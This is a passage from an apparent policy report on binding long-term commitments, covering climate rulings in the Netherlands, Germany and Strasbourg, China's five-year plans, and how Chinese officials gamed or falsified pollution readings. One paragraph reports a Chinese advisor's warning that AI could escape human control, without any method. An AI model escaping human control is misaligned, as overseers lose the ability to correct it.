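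The argument assumes that later governments will respect the limit. If they ignore it, the harsh restrictions never come, and people suffer from a hotter climate instead of lost freedom. The court would answer that the constitution forbids this, but a future government might still do it. The ruling has caused much debate among German lawyers, and Behrendt (2024), in *Intertemporaler Schutz grundrechtlicher Freiheit*, finds weaknesses in the court's idea of a freedom guaranteed over time.

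### The Swiss women and the missing limit

KlimaSeniorinnen, an association of older Swiss women, and four individual women took Switzerland to the European Court of Human Rights, which applies the treaty that Urgenda had used. The court ruled in *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024) that the right to private and family life includes protection from the serious effects of climate change on health and quality of life.

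The court gave governments little freedom over whether to set adequate climate goals, but much more over how to reach them. It faulted Switzerland for not putting a figure on its national emissions limit, "through a carbon budget or otherwise", and for not acting in good time. Switzerland had also breached the right of access to a court, because Swiss judges had never seriously examined the association's case.

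The order set no percentage or deadline for cutting emissions. Switzerland had to work out what measures to take, with help from the Committee of Ministers, through which the governments of the treaty's member states supervise compliance with the court's judgments.

### Living children and people not yet born

None of these three rulings let anyone sue on behalf of the unborn. The Dutch courts found it plausible that people already alive, especially the young, would face dangerous climate change. The German court said that unborn people do not yet have fundamental rights. The state has a duty to future generations, but individuals can bring a constitutional complaint only over their own rights. The court also refused to let two environmental associations sue as "advocates of nature".

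In Strasbourg the association won on behalf of its living members. The four women failed as individuals because the court set an especially high threshold for personal complaints, to stop people from suing only in the public interest. It let associations sue partly because of the need to share burdens between generations. On the same day it rejected as inadmissible a case brought by six young Portuguese people against 33 countries. They had not tried the Portuguese courts first, and the judges would not hold the other countries responsible for harm to people living outside their territory.

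Protecting today's children extends a government's obligations to about the end of this century, and most measures that help them will also help their descendants. The difference between protecting living children and protecting future generations matters more for a danger such as buried nuclear waste, which may harm only people not yet born.

The Philippine Supreme Court went further in *Oposa v. Factoran* (1993). The lawyer Antonio Oposa had sued on behalf of his own children, other children and generations yet unborn to cancel the country's logging licences. The court allowed the children to represent future generations, reasoning that each generation has a responsibility to preserve nature for the next. But the children could have sued on their own behalf alone, so the outcome did not depend on their representing the unborn. The ruling also sent the case back for trial without cancelling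 any licences. Its more lasting effect may be on Philippine court rules, which since 2010 have expressly allowed citizens to bring environmental cases on behalf of "generations yet unborn".

Colombia's Supreme Court recognised rights of future generations in 2018, after 25 children and young people sued over deforestation. It also declared the Colombian Amazon a holder of rights.

South Korea's Constitutional Court issued a ruling in 2024 that closely resembled the German one. One of the complainants was still a foetus when the case began. The court left the 2030 target in place but found the climate law unconstitutional because it set no targets for 2031 to 2049. It gave the legislature until the end of February 2026 to add them.

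The constitution of the US state of Montana promises a clean and healthful environment "for present and future generations". In *Held v. Montana*, 16 young people relied on this promise, but they had to prove that they had been harmed themselves. The state's highest court ruled in their favour in December 2024 and struck down a law that stopped officials from considering greenhouse gases when they reviewed projects.

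### The International Court of Justice and later rulings

In July 2025 the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, gave an opinion on climate change that the General Assembly requested after a campaign led by Vanuatu. The judges unanimously found that both treaties and customary international law require states to protect the climate. A government's emissions pledge must reflect its highest possible ambition, and a state can breach its duties by licensing or subsidising fossil fuels. A state that breaches its duties may owe compensation if the damage follows directly enough from the breach. The court used fairness between generations as a guide to interpreting these duties, so unborn people did not gain a right to sue.

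The opinion does not bind any government, and its influence depends on whether other courts adopt its reasoning. The Strasbourg court cited the opinion in October 2025 in *Greenpeace Nordic v. Norway*, a case about oil exploration in the Barents Sea. The court said governments must assess the emissions from burning oil and gas before they allow extraction. But Norway won because it could still make that assessment before production began.

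A claim over Bonaire, a Dutch island in the Caribbean, had more success. In January 2026 the district court in The Hague ruled that the Netherlands had given the islanders too little protection from climate change, and less than it gave people in the European part of the country. The court gave the state 18 months to write emissions limits for the whole economy into law. The judges relied on the Swiss ruling and drew on the International Court of Justice's opinion. The Swiss ruling can therefore put pressure on other governments that signed the treaty, even though Switzerland has resisted it. The Bonaire ruling came from a court of first instance, so higher courts may make the final decision.

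### Did governments obey?

International IDEA's *Urgenda Foundation v State of the Netherlands (Supreme Court, 2019)* reports that the Netherlands met its 2020 target, with emissions at least 25% below 1990 levels, but no longer met that standard in later years, partly because emissions rose again after the pandemic lockdowns. In late 2019 the government's environmental agency had forecast a cut of about 23% for 2020, with a range of 19% to 26%. Without the lockdowns, the state would probably have narrowly missed the target.

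The case nevertheless changed some decisions before the pandemic could have affected them. The government ordered the Hemweg coal plant to close in December 2019 instead of 2024, and a minister explicitly linked the closure to the 2018 appeal ruling. In March 2020, to reach the court's target, the government doubled that year's green energy subsidy budget to €4 billion. It did both even though the court had not threatened a fine. Mark Rutte was prime minister from before the first judgment until well after the deadline, so the case provides little evidence of how a hostile successor would have behaved.

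Germany responded faster and did more than the court had asked. Within three months of the order, parliament raised the 2030 target for cutting emissions from 55% to 65%, added an 88% target for 2040 and brought the date for climate neutrality forward from 2050 to 2045. The court had not required the tougher 2030 target or the earlier neutrality date. A national election was due that September and the Greens were doing well in the polls, so the governing parties also had electoral reasons to act.

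The next government kept those targets but made the law harder to enforce. In November 2023 a Berlin court ordered emergency programmes for transport and buildings, which had exceeded their yearly limits. The 2024 amendment removed the sector rules on which that order was based. The Constitutional Court had required targets after 2030 but left the means of reaching them largely to the legislature.

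The Swiss government paid the association's €80,000 costs on time but maintained in August 2024 that its climate policy already satisfied the judgment, according to International IDEA's *KlimaSeniorinnen v Switzerland (European Court of Human Rights, 2024)*. The laws the government cited were already under way before the ruling. Parliament's lower house had accused the court of judicial activism, and Oxford Human Rights Hub's *Implementing KlimaSeniorinnen* describes calls in Switzerland to leave the treaty.

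Switzerland has still had to account for its response. It filed an action report, the document a state submits when it considers its work finished. The association, other campaigners and Switzerland's human rights institution urged the Committee of Ministers to demand a plan of specific measures instead (EJIL: Talk!'s *Watch this space take 2*). The committee examined the case for a second time in September 2025, found the response insufficient and asked for another report in 2026. The association made its fourth submission early that year (KlimaSeniorinnen's *Fourth communication in accordance with Rule 9* (2026)), and the case was still open in April.

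This supervision continues when the government changes, which is useful for a long-term duty. But the committee cannot set an emissions limit for Switzerland, and its members are governments that may fear similar judgments against themselves.

Colombia is a better test of whether court orders survive a change of leader, and the result is discouraging. The Supreme Court gave the government four months to produce a plan against deforestation in the Amazon and five to draw up an "intergenerational pact" with the young people and local communities. Iván Duque became president four months after the ruling. His government missed the deadlines, the pact remained unfinished years later, and deforestation in the region rose in 2020. It fell sharply in 2023 under Duque's successor, Gustavo Petro, but armed groups that controlled parts of the forest had also restricted clearing. Protecting the forest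 also requires police, land titles and other work for people who live by clearing it, which a court cannot supply.

### Should judges decide climate policy?

Critics of these cases usually argue that elected politicians should decide how fast to cut emissions, since the choice affects taxes, jobs and household bills. American judges agreed with a version of this argument in *Juliana v. United States*, which 21 young people brought in 2015 over the federal government's support for fossil fuels. In 2020 an appeals court accepted much of their evidence of harm but dismissed the case by two votes to one, holding that judges could not design and supervise a plan to phase out fossil fuels. The US Supreme Court declined to revive the case in 2025.

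The Dutch state raised the same objection to Urgenda's claim. The Supreme Court agreed that climate policy belongs to the government and parliament, but said that courts must decide whether those bodies have stayed within the law. The Dutch constitution requires judges to apply human rights treaties, even against the government. The court also said that judges may order a result but may not order parliament to pass a law with particular contents. The state could still choose how to reach 25%.

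This reply is convincing on the judges' authority to enforce a treaty the Netherlands had accepted, but weaker on the cost of complying. A government ordered to cut emissions by a fixed date may have to take money from other programmes, and the judges did not have to weigh those programmes against one another.

The German court also justified intervening on the ground that election cycles draw politicians towards the short term and future generations "naturally have no voice" in today's politics. For this reason, it held, the constitution deliberately limits what a majority may decide. But the court intervened cautiously. It left the temperature goal to the legislature and objected to ministers setting the later limits without proper direction from parliament.

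Courts also face a trade-off between restraint and effect. The Dutch order set a numerical target and a deadline, so anyone could check whether the state had complied. The Strasbourg court left much more to Switzerland's discretion, which made the judgment easier to defend on democratic grounds but also made it easier for the government to say it had already complied.

### Does the duty bind later generations?

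Germany added Article 20a to its constitution in 1994, and people born since must live under it. Critics of entrenched duties say that one generation should not impose its priorities on the next, which may be richer, have better technology or want something else.

One reply, drawn from the German court's reasoning, is that inaction also binds later generations. A parliament can repeal a climate target, but it cannot at present undo the warming from carbon dioxide that an earlier parliament allowed. The court wanted future generations to be able to preserve the natural world without "radical abstinence".

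This reply works best for irreversible harm, and it does not justify fixing every detail of policy in advance. The court accepted this limit when it told parliament to extend the targets in stages and did not demand a complete timetable to 2050. It reasoned that setting the path too early could leave better technologies unused if they emerged later. The duty must also be balanced against other constitutional rights, although it carries more weight as the climate gets worse. Future Germans can still amend Article 20a, but only with two-thirds majorities in both houses of parliament.

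## How China's five-year plans make a goal binding

In China, a long-term goal becomes binding when the Communist Party's leaders put it in a five-year plan as a target the government must meet, then divide the work among ministries and provinces. Chinese courts cannot rule that these leaders have broken a duty to future generations, as German courts can with parliament.

The Chinese Communist Party took the idea of five-year plans from Stalin's Soviet Union and began its first in 1953. *Plenums and plans in China* (Harris, 2026) describes a shift since then from directives to guidelines. The fifteenth plan, for 2026 to 2030, covers areas ranging from computing power to nursing beds but leaves most production to markets.

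### From the Party's proposals to provincial plans

Work on a plan can start two years before its publication, according to China Economic Review's *China's latest five-year plan could be its last*. In the autumn before the plan begins, the Party's Central Committee, which has about 200 full members, approves broad recommendations. The National Development and Reform Commission, the government's planning ministry, then drafts the detailed text with other ministries. The commission consults experts and the public, but the draft goes back to the Party leadership before the legislature votes on it.

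That legislature, the National People's Congress, meets for about a week each March. Its finance committee examines the proposals beforehand, and delegates discuss the draft during the session but change little. Patel (2026), in *What does China's 15th 'five-year plan' mean for climate change?*, found no significant differences between the draft of 5 March 2026 and the final plan. One of the few additions was a mention of geothermal energy.

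After the congress approves the national plan, ministries write plans for their own sectors, and the energy agency alone expects to issue five. Each province sends its draft plan to the planning commission, which checks it against the national one. Every year the government turns the main national targets into annual ones. About halfway through the five years, the State Council, China's cabinet, reviews progress and, with the Party's consent, reports to the Standing Committee, which acts for the congress between sessions. A final assessment goes to the full congress with the next draft plan.

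In *规划* ("Planning"), Heilmann and Melton argue that Western scholars overlooked how much the planning process still mattered after China's move to markets. They describe a continuing cycle in which central and local officials negotiate, draft, experiment, evaluate and adjust, so the published plan is only one stage. Their English article, *The Reinvention of Development Planning in China, 1993–2012*, highlights the experiments planners built into national plans and the introduction of mid-course evaluations.

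Being able to revise a plan helps when a goal is distant and nobody knows the best way to reach it, but it also lets officials loosen a target that has become inconvenient. In *The Return of Planning in China*, a reply to Heilmann and Melton, Naughton (2013) agreed that planning had revived but wanted a clearer account of how the planners' tools produced results. Naughton also warned that the revival might have distorted markets and made the economy less efficient.

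### Energy intensity in the eleventh plan

The eleventh plan (2006–2010), the first under Hu Jintao, separated binding targets from indicative ones. An indicative target describes what the government expects companies and households to achieve, and officials only have to create favourable conditions for it. A binding target commits the government to doing something itself, so someone in government has to be responsible for meeting it.

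The best-known binding target was a 20% cut in energy intensity, the energy used per unit of GDP. Energy intensity had risen in the years before the plan as heavy industry boomed. The State Council gave each province a quota. Many received the national figure of 20%, but Guangdong, which already used energy fairly efficiently, received 16%, and Shandong, which had more heavy industry, 22%. Provinces then divided their quotas among cities and large companies.

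The government reported a national cut of 19.1%, just short of the target. Officials had career reasons to exaggerate their results, so the figure may be too high. The earlier rise did reverse, which suggests that the target had an effect, although the government was also closing old factories for other reasons.

The target was for energy use per unit of GDP, so total energy use could still rise, whereas a British carbon budget caps total emissions. If GDP grows by 10% a year, it is 61% larger after five years, and a country that uses 20% less energy per unit of GDP still uses 29% more energy overall (1.61 × 0.8 ≈ 1.29).

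### The fourteenth plan's carbon target

The fourteenth plan (2021–2025) had eight binding targets, and the government exceeded some of them. Forests now cover more than 25% of the country, against a target of 24.1%. Grain production capacity reached about 695 million tonnes, against a target of 650 million.

The energy and carbon targets were harder to meet. According to Dialogue Earth's *China's new carbon target tests balance between GDP growth and climate action*, energy intensity fell by 12.2%, short of the 13.5% target. The shortfall is surprising because Yin (2025), in *China can meet most 2025 climate targets, except carbon intensity goal*, had reported that a change in the calculation method made the energy target easy to meet. The two assessments may use different measures.

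The plan also required an 18% cut in carbon intensity, the carbon dioxide emitted per unit of GDP. In 2021, analysts expected China to achieve a cut of 20% or more. By 2025 China was well behind, and the environment minister blamed the pandemic, extreme weather and trade tensions. Researchers at the London School of Economics put the five-year cut at 12.4%, but the official figure in the fifteenth plan is 17.7%.

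Lauri Myllyvirta, an analyst at the Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air, told Patel that an "opportunistic" change of method probably explained the difference. The official figure now covers emissions from industrial processes, such as the chemical reaction that makes cement, as well as from energy. Cement output fell during China's property slump, so including these emissions makes the record look better.

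A measure that covers more emissions is defensible in itself, but the government applied it to a period that was already over and compared the result with a target based on the old measure. Changing the definition can have much the same effect as lowering the target. According to the state broadcaster CGTN (2025), the government generally may not lower a binding target, and any adjustment needs a review by the Standing Committee and a public explanation.

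The new measure also makes it harder to judge China's progress towards its international pledge to cut carbon intensity by more than 65% between 2005 and 2030. China had cut it by about 48% by 2020, and on the old measure a further 12.4% cut brought it to just over 45% of its 2005 level. Reaching 35% would require another cut of about 23%, but the fifteenth plan requires only 17%, on the new measure. If the economy grows by 5% a year, a 17% cut allows emissions to rise by about 6% over five years (Myllyvirta estimates a possible rise of 3–6%), whereas a 23% cut would have required them to fall by about 2%.

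China's planning commission helps write the plan and does the detailed work of evaluating it, whereas in Britain a committee independent of ministers reports on progress towards the carbon budgets.

### Binding targets for 2030, and the text on AI

The fifteenth plan has 20 main targets, eight of them binding. The targets for GDP growth, unemployment and research spending are indicative. The binding targets appear below, with figures from EUCLERA's English translation, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*.

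| Binding target | Level in 2025 | Target for 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Average schooling of working-age people | 11.3 years | 11.7 years |
| Cut in carbon intensity over five years | 17.7% (new measure) | 17% |
| Non-fossil share of energy use | 21.7% | 25% |
| Fine particles in city air (micrograms per cubic metre) | 28 | Below 27 |
| Surface water of good quality | 80% | 85% |
| Forest cover | 25.1% (2024) | 25.8% |
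| Grain production capacity | 695 million tonnes | About 725 million tonnes |
| Energy production capacity (coal equivalent) | 5.13 billion tonnes | 5.8 billion tonnes |

A binding target can be modest. The plan requires city air to improve only slightly in five years. The water target looks odd, because the government reports elsewhere in the plan that more than 90% of surface water already meets the standard. The two figures presumably come from different monitoring methods.

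No binding target in the fifteenth plan concerns AI, although AI has a larger place in it than in the fourteenth. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (AI Safety in China, 2026) counts 30 mentions of AI. Most concern its use in industry, science and public services, and the plan includes a cautious commitment to explore routes to general AI. The government also promises to improve AI laws and ethics guidelines, and to strengthen algorithm registration and security assessments. It plans to manage risks throughout an AI system's life, with monitoring, early warning and emergency response. The fourteenth plan referred only briefly to AI safety technology.

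The new text lists data abuse, deepfakes and breaches of privacy as specific harms. At the March meetings, Qi Xiangdong, who chairs a cybersecurity company and sits on a national advisory body, warned of a more serious danger, that AI could escape human control. The industry minister also told reporters that AI must remain under people's control. The plan set no target for either concern.

The plan's closest thing to an AI target is an indicative economic one. The government expects core digital industries to produce 12.5% of GDP by 2030, up from 10.5% in 2024. Ministries may still have to act on what the plan says about safety, because it tells them to assign responsibility for security tasks as well as for binding targets. But without an agreed measure of AI safety, the mid-term reviewers will struggle to tell whether a ministry has done enough.

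### The planning law of March 2026

The congress approved the fifteenth plan on 12 March 2026 and passed the National Development Planning Law the same day. NPC Observer's *Chinese Legislature Revokes Landmark 1985 Delegation of Economic Lawmaking Power* (2026) explains that the planning law mostly codifies existing practice. The process had previously followed custom, a 2018 document from the Party and the State Council, and legislative rules on economic oversight. The law is also the first Chinese statute to give Party documents and institutions detailed roles.

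Under the text published by Hubei Daily (2026), the State Council must base each plan on the Central Committee's recommendations. A published plan may be changed only if the State Council proposes the change, the Party leadership agrees, and the Standing Committee approves it. This rule gives ministers and provincial governors less freedom to depart from the plan, but it does little to restrain the Party's leaders, who can start the procedure themselves and expect the Standing Committee to approve.

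The law does not mention binding targets, set a penalty for missing one or let citizens sue. Progress on the plan is an "important reference" for judging whether ministries and regions have done their duty, and officials who neglect their planning work can be punished. In *how consequential is China's new Planning Law?* (2026), China Policy considers the rules on unauthorised changes too vague to have much force. It also expects the law to leave less room for local experiments, which were central to the cycle that Heilmann and Melton described.

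Public scrutiny may weaken too. Two earlier drafts of the law required the government to publish the mid-term review, whereas the final version requires publication "in an appropriate manner", which could justify leaving parts out (Wei, *Law on National Development Plans*, 2026). The final version also requires the government to accept public supervision, but Trivium China expects less oversight overall (*New law signals reduced public oversight of five-year plan implementation*, 2026). Outsiders need detailed figures to notice something like the new carbon measure.

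### Goals under Hu Jintao and Xi Jinping

Officials present the plans as a way to keep the same goals when leaders change. In *关于《中华人民共和国国家发展规划法（草案）》的说明*, the speech that introduced the planning law to the congress, Li Hongzhong (2026) spoke of following one blueprint to the end, with each term of office continuing the work of the last. Beijing Review (2025), a state magazine, contrasts this continuity with Western democracies, where priorities can change with each election.

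The energy and carbon targets offer some support. The table uses figures from the Center for Global Sustainability (2026), a research centre at the University of Maryland, and from Patel.

| Plan | Party leader at approval | Cut in energy intensity | Cut in carbon intensity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eleventh, 2006–10 | Hu | 20% | No target |
| Twelfth, 2011–15 | Hu | 16% | 17% |
| Thirteenth, 2016–20 | Xi | 15% | 18% |
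| Fourteenth, 2021–25 | Xi | 13.5% | 18% |
| Fifteenth, 2026–30 | Xi | No binding target | 17% (new measure) |

Xi became Party leader in November 2012, less than two years into the twelfth plan. He kept both targets, renewed them in the next two plans and extended China's international commitments. Carbon Brief's *China's new carbon metric leaves Germany-sized gap in its emissions* reports that China made a carbon intensity pledge in 2009, under Hu, announced a stronger one for 2030 in 2014, and raised it again in 2021.

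Hu's two plans included a binding limit on the size of the population, in line with the one-child policy. Under Xi, the Party ended that policy in 2015, and the thirteenth plan's main targets no longer included a limit. The fifteenth plan has a chapter on building a "birth-friendly society". The change was reasonable, since China was ageing and had too few births to sustain its population, but it shows that a binding target lasts only while the leadership wants it.

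These cases could also mean that each plan just records what the current leader wants, and that Xi kept the energy and carbon targets because he agreed with them. The planning law supports this reading, since it requires planners to follow Xi Jinping Thought, the leader's official doctrine, and gives the Party leadership a say at every important stage. The binding energy target also disappeared in 2026 without a change of leader, although the government had long planned to replace controls on energy with controls on carbon.

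The evidence cannot settle the matter, because China has had only one change of top leader since binding targets began, and three of the five plans in the table are Xi's own. His succession was also a mild test. He had sat on the Party's highest committee since 2007, so he was already part of the leadership that approved the twelfth plan, and he had no rival party's programme to undo.

Leaders below the national level change much more often than those at the top. China Policy reports that local plans tend to shift when officials move on, because their successors start their own showpiece projects and borrow to pay for them. A binding national target can limit this, because a new provincial leader inherits the province's share of the target and cannot change the national plan.

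## How cadre evaluation carries China's targets to officials

A provincial governor takes on a share of a national target by signing a contract. *Watering Down Environmental Regulation in China*, by He, Wang and Zhang, describes the procedure for water pollution under Hu Jintao. Once a province had its quota, the governor signed an individual responsibility contract that recorded the commitment and a plan for meeting it. Governors then set requirements for the leaders of prefectures (the level between province and county, usually a city and its surrounding area) and counties, and made the results a criterion for promotion.

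A governor can fulfil the contract only if the prefectures meet their targets, so officials at each level have a personal reason to press those below. In a city or county, the pressure falls on the Party secretary, who ranks first, and the mayor. Eaton and Kostka (2014), in *Authoritarian Environmentalism Undermined?*, note that these leaders control almost every major local decision. Local governments have even cut off water and electricity to factories that broke energy rules.

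### Points and vetoes

Evaluators turn many of the targets into points. Ghanem and Zhang (2013), in *Effortless Perfection*, give the formula for air quality in a yearly environmental ranking of 113 cities. Under the eleventh plan, a city with automated monitors earned 20 points if more than 85% of days were "blue-sky days", when an air pollution index stayed below 100. It earned nothing if the share was under 30%. In between, its score was

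20 × (p − 0.30) / 0.55

where p is the share of blue-sky days. Each extra blue-sky day was therefore worth a tenth of a point, up to about 310 days a year. Any more were worth nothing.

Some targets also carry a veto. An official who misses such a target loses the chance of promotion or honours for that year, however good their other results are. Birth control and public order have long had this status, and in 2007 the central government extended it to energy saving and pollution.

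The table shows how points and a veto interact. The cities, weights and scores are invented, but the air score is calculated with the real formula. Actual scoring sheets have many more lines.

| Invented example | Maximum | City A | City B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic growth | 40 | 38 | 28 |
| Public services | 20 | 15 | 15 |
| Blue-sky days (270 in A, 250 in B) | 20 | 16 | 14 |
| Energy saving (veto target) | 20 | 8, missed | 18, met |
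| Total | 100 | 77 | 75 |

City A ranks first on points, but its mayor cannot be promoted because the city missed its energy target. Suppose A could have met the target by closing a steelworks, gaining 10 points for energy and losing 15 for growth. Its score would have fallen from 77 to 72, but because of the veto, the closure would still have been better for the mayor's career.

### When pollution began to count

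The tenth plan (2001–2005) and the eleventh set the same target for cutting sulphur dioxide, a gas from burning coal that causes acid rain. According to Shen's *Case of Sulfur Dioxide Control*, emissions rose by 28% under the tenth plan and fell by 14% under the eleventh, although the economy grew healthily in both periods. The most notable change came in 2006, when the Party tied local leaders' promotion to meeting the target. The government also changed the financial incentives for polluters, so evaluation was not the only cause. But the contrast suggests that a target has little effect until officials' careers depend on it. It also means that national leaders can redirect the whole system within a few years by changing the criteria they use to evaluate officials.

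Chen, Li and Lu (2018), in *Career concerns and multitasking local bureaucrats*, tried to isolate the effect of evaluation. In late 2005 the central government made sulphur dioxide cuts the main criterion for judging city mayors and Party secretaries. Cities in the "Two Control Zones", which the government had already chosen for tighter control of acid rain and sulphur dioxide, had to make larger cuts. The researchers compared changes in these cities with changes elsewhere, so that anything affecting both groups equally, such as a national boom, would cancel out. Emissions fell significantly, and so did GDP growth, which officials had accepted in order to meet the new goal. The comparison could still mislead if another policy, such as support for cleaner power stations, reached the zones more than other cities at the same time.

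In *Compliance, efficiency and instrument choice*, Stoerk checked the official record against NASA satellite data and judged that the eleventh plan had met its sulphur dioxide target. Stoerk also estimated that a market in emission permits would have cost 25% less on average. Evaluation had less effect on companies with political protection. Maurel and Pernet found that industries dominated by state-owned firms were 42% less sensitive to it.

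### Cleaner water above the monitors

River monitoring stations detect only pollution that flows down to them, so a factory just downstream does not affect the reading. A study by He and colleagues used this to test what officials were really trying to achieve, comparing polluting firms immediately upstream of a station with similar firms immediately downstream, using data from 2000 to 2007.

The upstream firms emitted over 57% less chemical oxygen demand, a standard measure of organic pollution in water. They also produced over 24% less from the same inputs, because they had spent heavily on equipment and changes that reduced pollution but did not increase output. The gap opened only after 2003, when the central government began to link water readings to promotion. It came mainly from cities whose leaders still had a chance of promotion, and there was no such gap among firms in industries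 that do not pollute. The government had chosen the monitoring sites in the 1990s, before the readings affected careers, and largely for hydrological reasons, so their location is unlikely to explain the result.

Average water quality readings improved by more than 0.6 of a grade on a six-grade scale between 2002 and 2007. But those readings came from the places where officials had the most reason to clean up, so they probably overstate the improvement in the rivers as a whole. The controls cost more than 800 billion yuan over the period, according to an estimate by He and colleagues.

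Officials also neglected pollutants that their evaluations did not score. In *The Consequences of Spatially Differentiated Water Pollution Regulation in China*, Chen, Kahn and colleagues found that the focus on chemical oxygen demand along the Yangtze gave officials little reason to reduce more harmful substances such as petroleum. Officials can also offset a strict rule in one field by relaxing one in another. After central supervisors reduced illegal land use, cities loosened pollution controls to protect growth, according to *Land Use Supervision and Environmental Pollution*. Both problems arise when a measure covers only part of what matters, as any score for AI safety would.

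Officials can stop trying once a target is safe, as the blue-sky formula would suggest. *Hybrid Contracts, Multitasking, and Incentives* (Cao, Weng and colleagues, 2023) found that daily air quality deteriorated significantly once a city was certain to meet its target for the year. When a city was certain to miss, its air tended to improve, perhaps because officials feared a worse punishment for missing by a lot. Other officials act only when a reading is bad. *Environmental Regulation and Firm-Level Productivity* (He, Wang and Zhang, 2018) describes one city's internal order of December 2017 telling a list of polluting firms to shut temporarily, for a period that depended on the readings at three monitoring stations.

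### False readings and automatic monitors

Changing the figures is easier than closing a factory. Ghanem and Zhang looked for signs of this in daily air data from 113 cities between 2001 and 2010. True pollution levels should vary smoothly, with about as many days slightly over the blue-sky limit as slightly under it. If a city reports many days just under the limit and hardly any just over, somebody has probably lowered the numbers. About half the cities had a suspicious break at the limit in their figures for PM10, particles up to 10 micrometres across. Closing factories for a day would not produce such a break, because nobody can control pollution that precisely. The suspicious reports were more common on days with good visibility, when residents were less likely to notice.

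This test detects cheating only near the limit. A larger problem emerged when the central government automated the stations, mostly in 2012 and 2013, so that readings went to Beijing in real time. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2019) compared reports from 654 stations in 123 cities just before and just after the switch. Reported PM10 jumped by 35 micrograms per cubic metre, about a third of the average after automation. Satellite readings did not jump, and the stations used the same equipment to measure PM10 as before, so the earlier reports had been too low. The paper found significant underreporting in 33 of the 74 cities it could assess separately, and the underreporting was worse in poor and heavily polluted cities.

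Automation made it harder to alter readings after they were recorded, but officials could still interfere with the air around the sensors. In October 2016 police arrested five environmental officials in Xi'an for stuffing cotton yarn into the monitors, according to Caixin Global's *Northern China Chokes on Fake Emissions Data* (2017). Other cities sprayed water near the sensors.

In 2016 the central government took control of air-monitoring stations away from the cities and hired six private firms to run them. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (Fisman, Wang and Ye, 2026) found that cities responded by giving other business to the firm that monitored them. The probability of such a contract rose by 16.6 percentage points, from a base of 12.5%. The increase came from cities whose leaders were 57 or younger, and so still young enough to be promoted. After a contract, the city's stations reported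 cleaner air while satellites showed no change, and officials took fewer enforcement actions against air polluters near the stations. The paper estimates that collusion undid 65% to 130% of the reform's improvement in cities that signed these contracts.

Companies have their own reasons to report false figures. Karplus, Zhang and Almond (2018), in *Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China*, examined 256 coal plants in four provinces around July 2014, when stricter limits on sulphur dioxide took effect. They compared the plants' own monitors with satellite readings for 35 plants that were isolated from other large ones. Where the new limit was 200 milligrams per cubic metre, the plants reported a fall of 33% and satellites showed 21%. In the most polluted and populous regions, where the limit was 50 milligrams, the plants reported a fall of 51%, but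 satellites showed almost no change. (The study uses a logarithmic scale, on which 51% is about 40% in ordinary terms.) An official whose career depends on lower emissions has little reason to question a plant that reports them, though these figures do not show that officials cheated, because they came from the plants.

### Short terms under a long plan

The Party moves local leaders often, to stop them from siding with local interests against Beijing. Eaton and Kostka collected career data on 898 city Party secretaries appointed between 1993 and 2011. The secretaries served an average of 3.8 years, although the recommended term was five, and almost a quarter left within two. Average tenure fell from 4.2 years in the 1990s to 3.3 years between 2002 and 2011, so a typical secretary's term was shorter than a five-year plan.

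Eaton and Kostka also carried out 89 interviews in three provinces, mostly with officials. They concluded that leaders who expected to move soon preferred quick, visible projects. Many planted trees, which raised forest cover within a year, and put off the slow work of reducing dependence on coal. In one Shandong county, the head of environmental protection complained about a plan to build a sewage plant in every town. Expanding the existing plant and its pipes would have been cheaper, but separate plants sounded more impressive to superiors, and later leaders would have to pay for them.

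Officials could leave energy targets to their successors in the same way. Cutting energy intensity by 20% over five years requires cuts of about 4.4% a year. If a leader manages only 2% a year and moves after two years, the next leader must cut 5.9% a year for three years. An official in Chenzhou, a city in Hunan, said that some leaders had done this by choosing low targets for their first years, and gave it as one reason the government put more emphasis on annual targets in the twelfth plan.

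The eleventh plan's energy targets fell due at the end of 2010, and some local governments met them only at the last moment, by cutting electricity to homes, villages and even hospitals. Households use energy but add little to measured GDP, so cutting their power lowers energy intensity with little effect on growth. Other governments temporarily closed factories that used a lot of energy, a practice known as "sleeping management". Local leaders could fulfil their contracts this way without making the economy more efficient.

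Frequent moves also interrupt good projects. Baoding, a city in Hebei, changed its Party secretary 13 times between 2000 and 2010, and each time departments delayed environmental decisions for months or even a year while they worked out what the new leader wanted. By contrast, recent Party secretaries in Xiaoyi, a coal-dependent county in Shanxi, had stayed for an average of 8.3 years, and the county spent seven years preparing a successful bid for national support to move away from coal. This is only one county, and its leaders may have stayed longer because they were successful.

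Rotation has some advantages for the environment too. Officials bring ideas from other places, and one who has worked in the coal bureau knows how to deal with mine owners. In 2006 the central government told leaders to serve their full terms, but Eaton and Kostka found no sign that tenure had lengthened.

### Does performance win promotion?

Scholars disagree about how much good results help an official's career. In *The Political Management of Mayors in Post-Deng China*, Landry studied the mayors of all prefecture-level cities from 1990 to 2000 and found that a city's economic performance had little effect on its mayor's career. Ghanem and Zhang cite later work by Zheng and colleagues, which found that both economic growth and environmental performance affected a mayor's chances of promotion.

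The rival explanation is patronage, in which senior leaders promote people with personal ties to them. Landry, Lü and Duan (2018), in *Does Performance Matter?*, found that economic performance mattered more for promotion at lower levels of government than at higher ones. Loyalty matters more at the provincial level because a capable provincial leader, unlike a county leader, may become a rival to the people at the top. Jia, Kudamatsu and Seim (2015), in *Political Selection in China*, found that performance and connections reinforced each other among provincial leaders. Strong growth helped mainly those who already had ties to a top politician.

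If both findings are right, a target should motivate a county leader more reliably than it motivates a governor without a patron. But these studies measured performance mainly by economic growth, so they cannot show how much missing a pollution target damages a career.

Evaluation can still change behaviour if officials believe that it matters. The extra controls upstream of water monitors and the contracts for monitoring firms were concentrated where leaders could still hope for promotion, which suggests that many officials believe it does. Fear may also motivate them. *The psychology of local officials* (2018) argues that the close link between targets and careers encourages officials to avoid any error or failure.

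### Inspections and lifelong accountability under Xi

Under Xi, the Party has tried to give growth less weight in evaluating officials and to make punishment more likely. In 2013 it told personnel departments not to rank local leaders by GDP. Between the end of 2015 and 2017, central inspection teams visited every province to look for environmental violations. The South China Morning Post's *Something’s in the air as environment becomes new battleground for China’s cadres* quotes Daniel Gardner, a specialist on Chinese environmental policy, as saying that punishing officials as well as industries was "something new".

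Inspectors can look inside factories and do not have to rely on reports from the officials they are judging. Caixin Global reported that in 2017 inspectors in northern China uncovered a small industry of consultants who falsified emissions data. But inspection teams leave after a few weeks, and factories that closed for the visit can then reopen.

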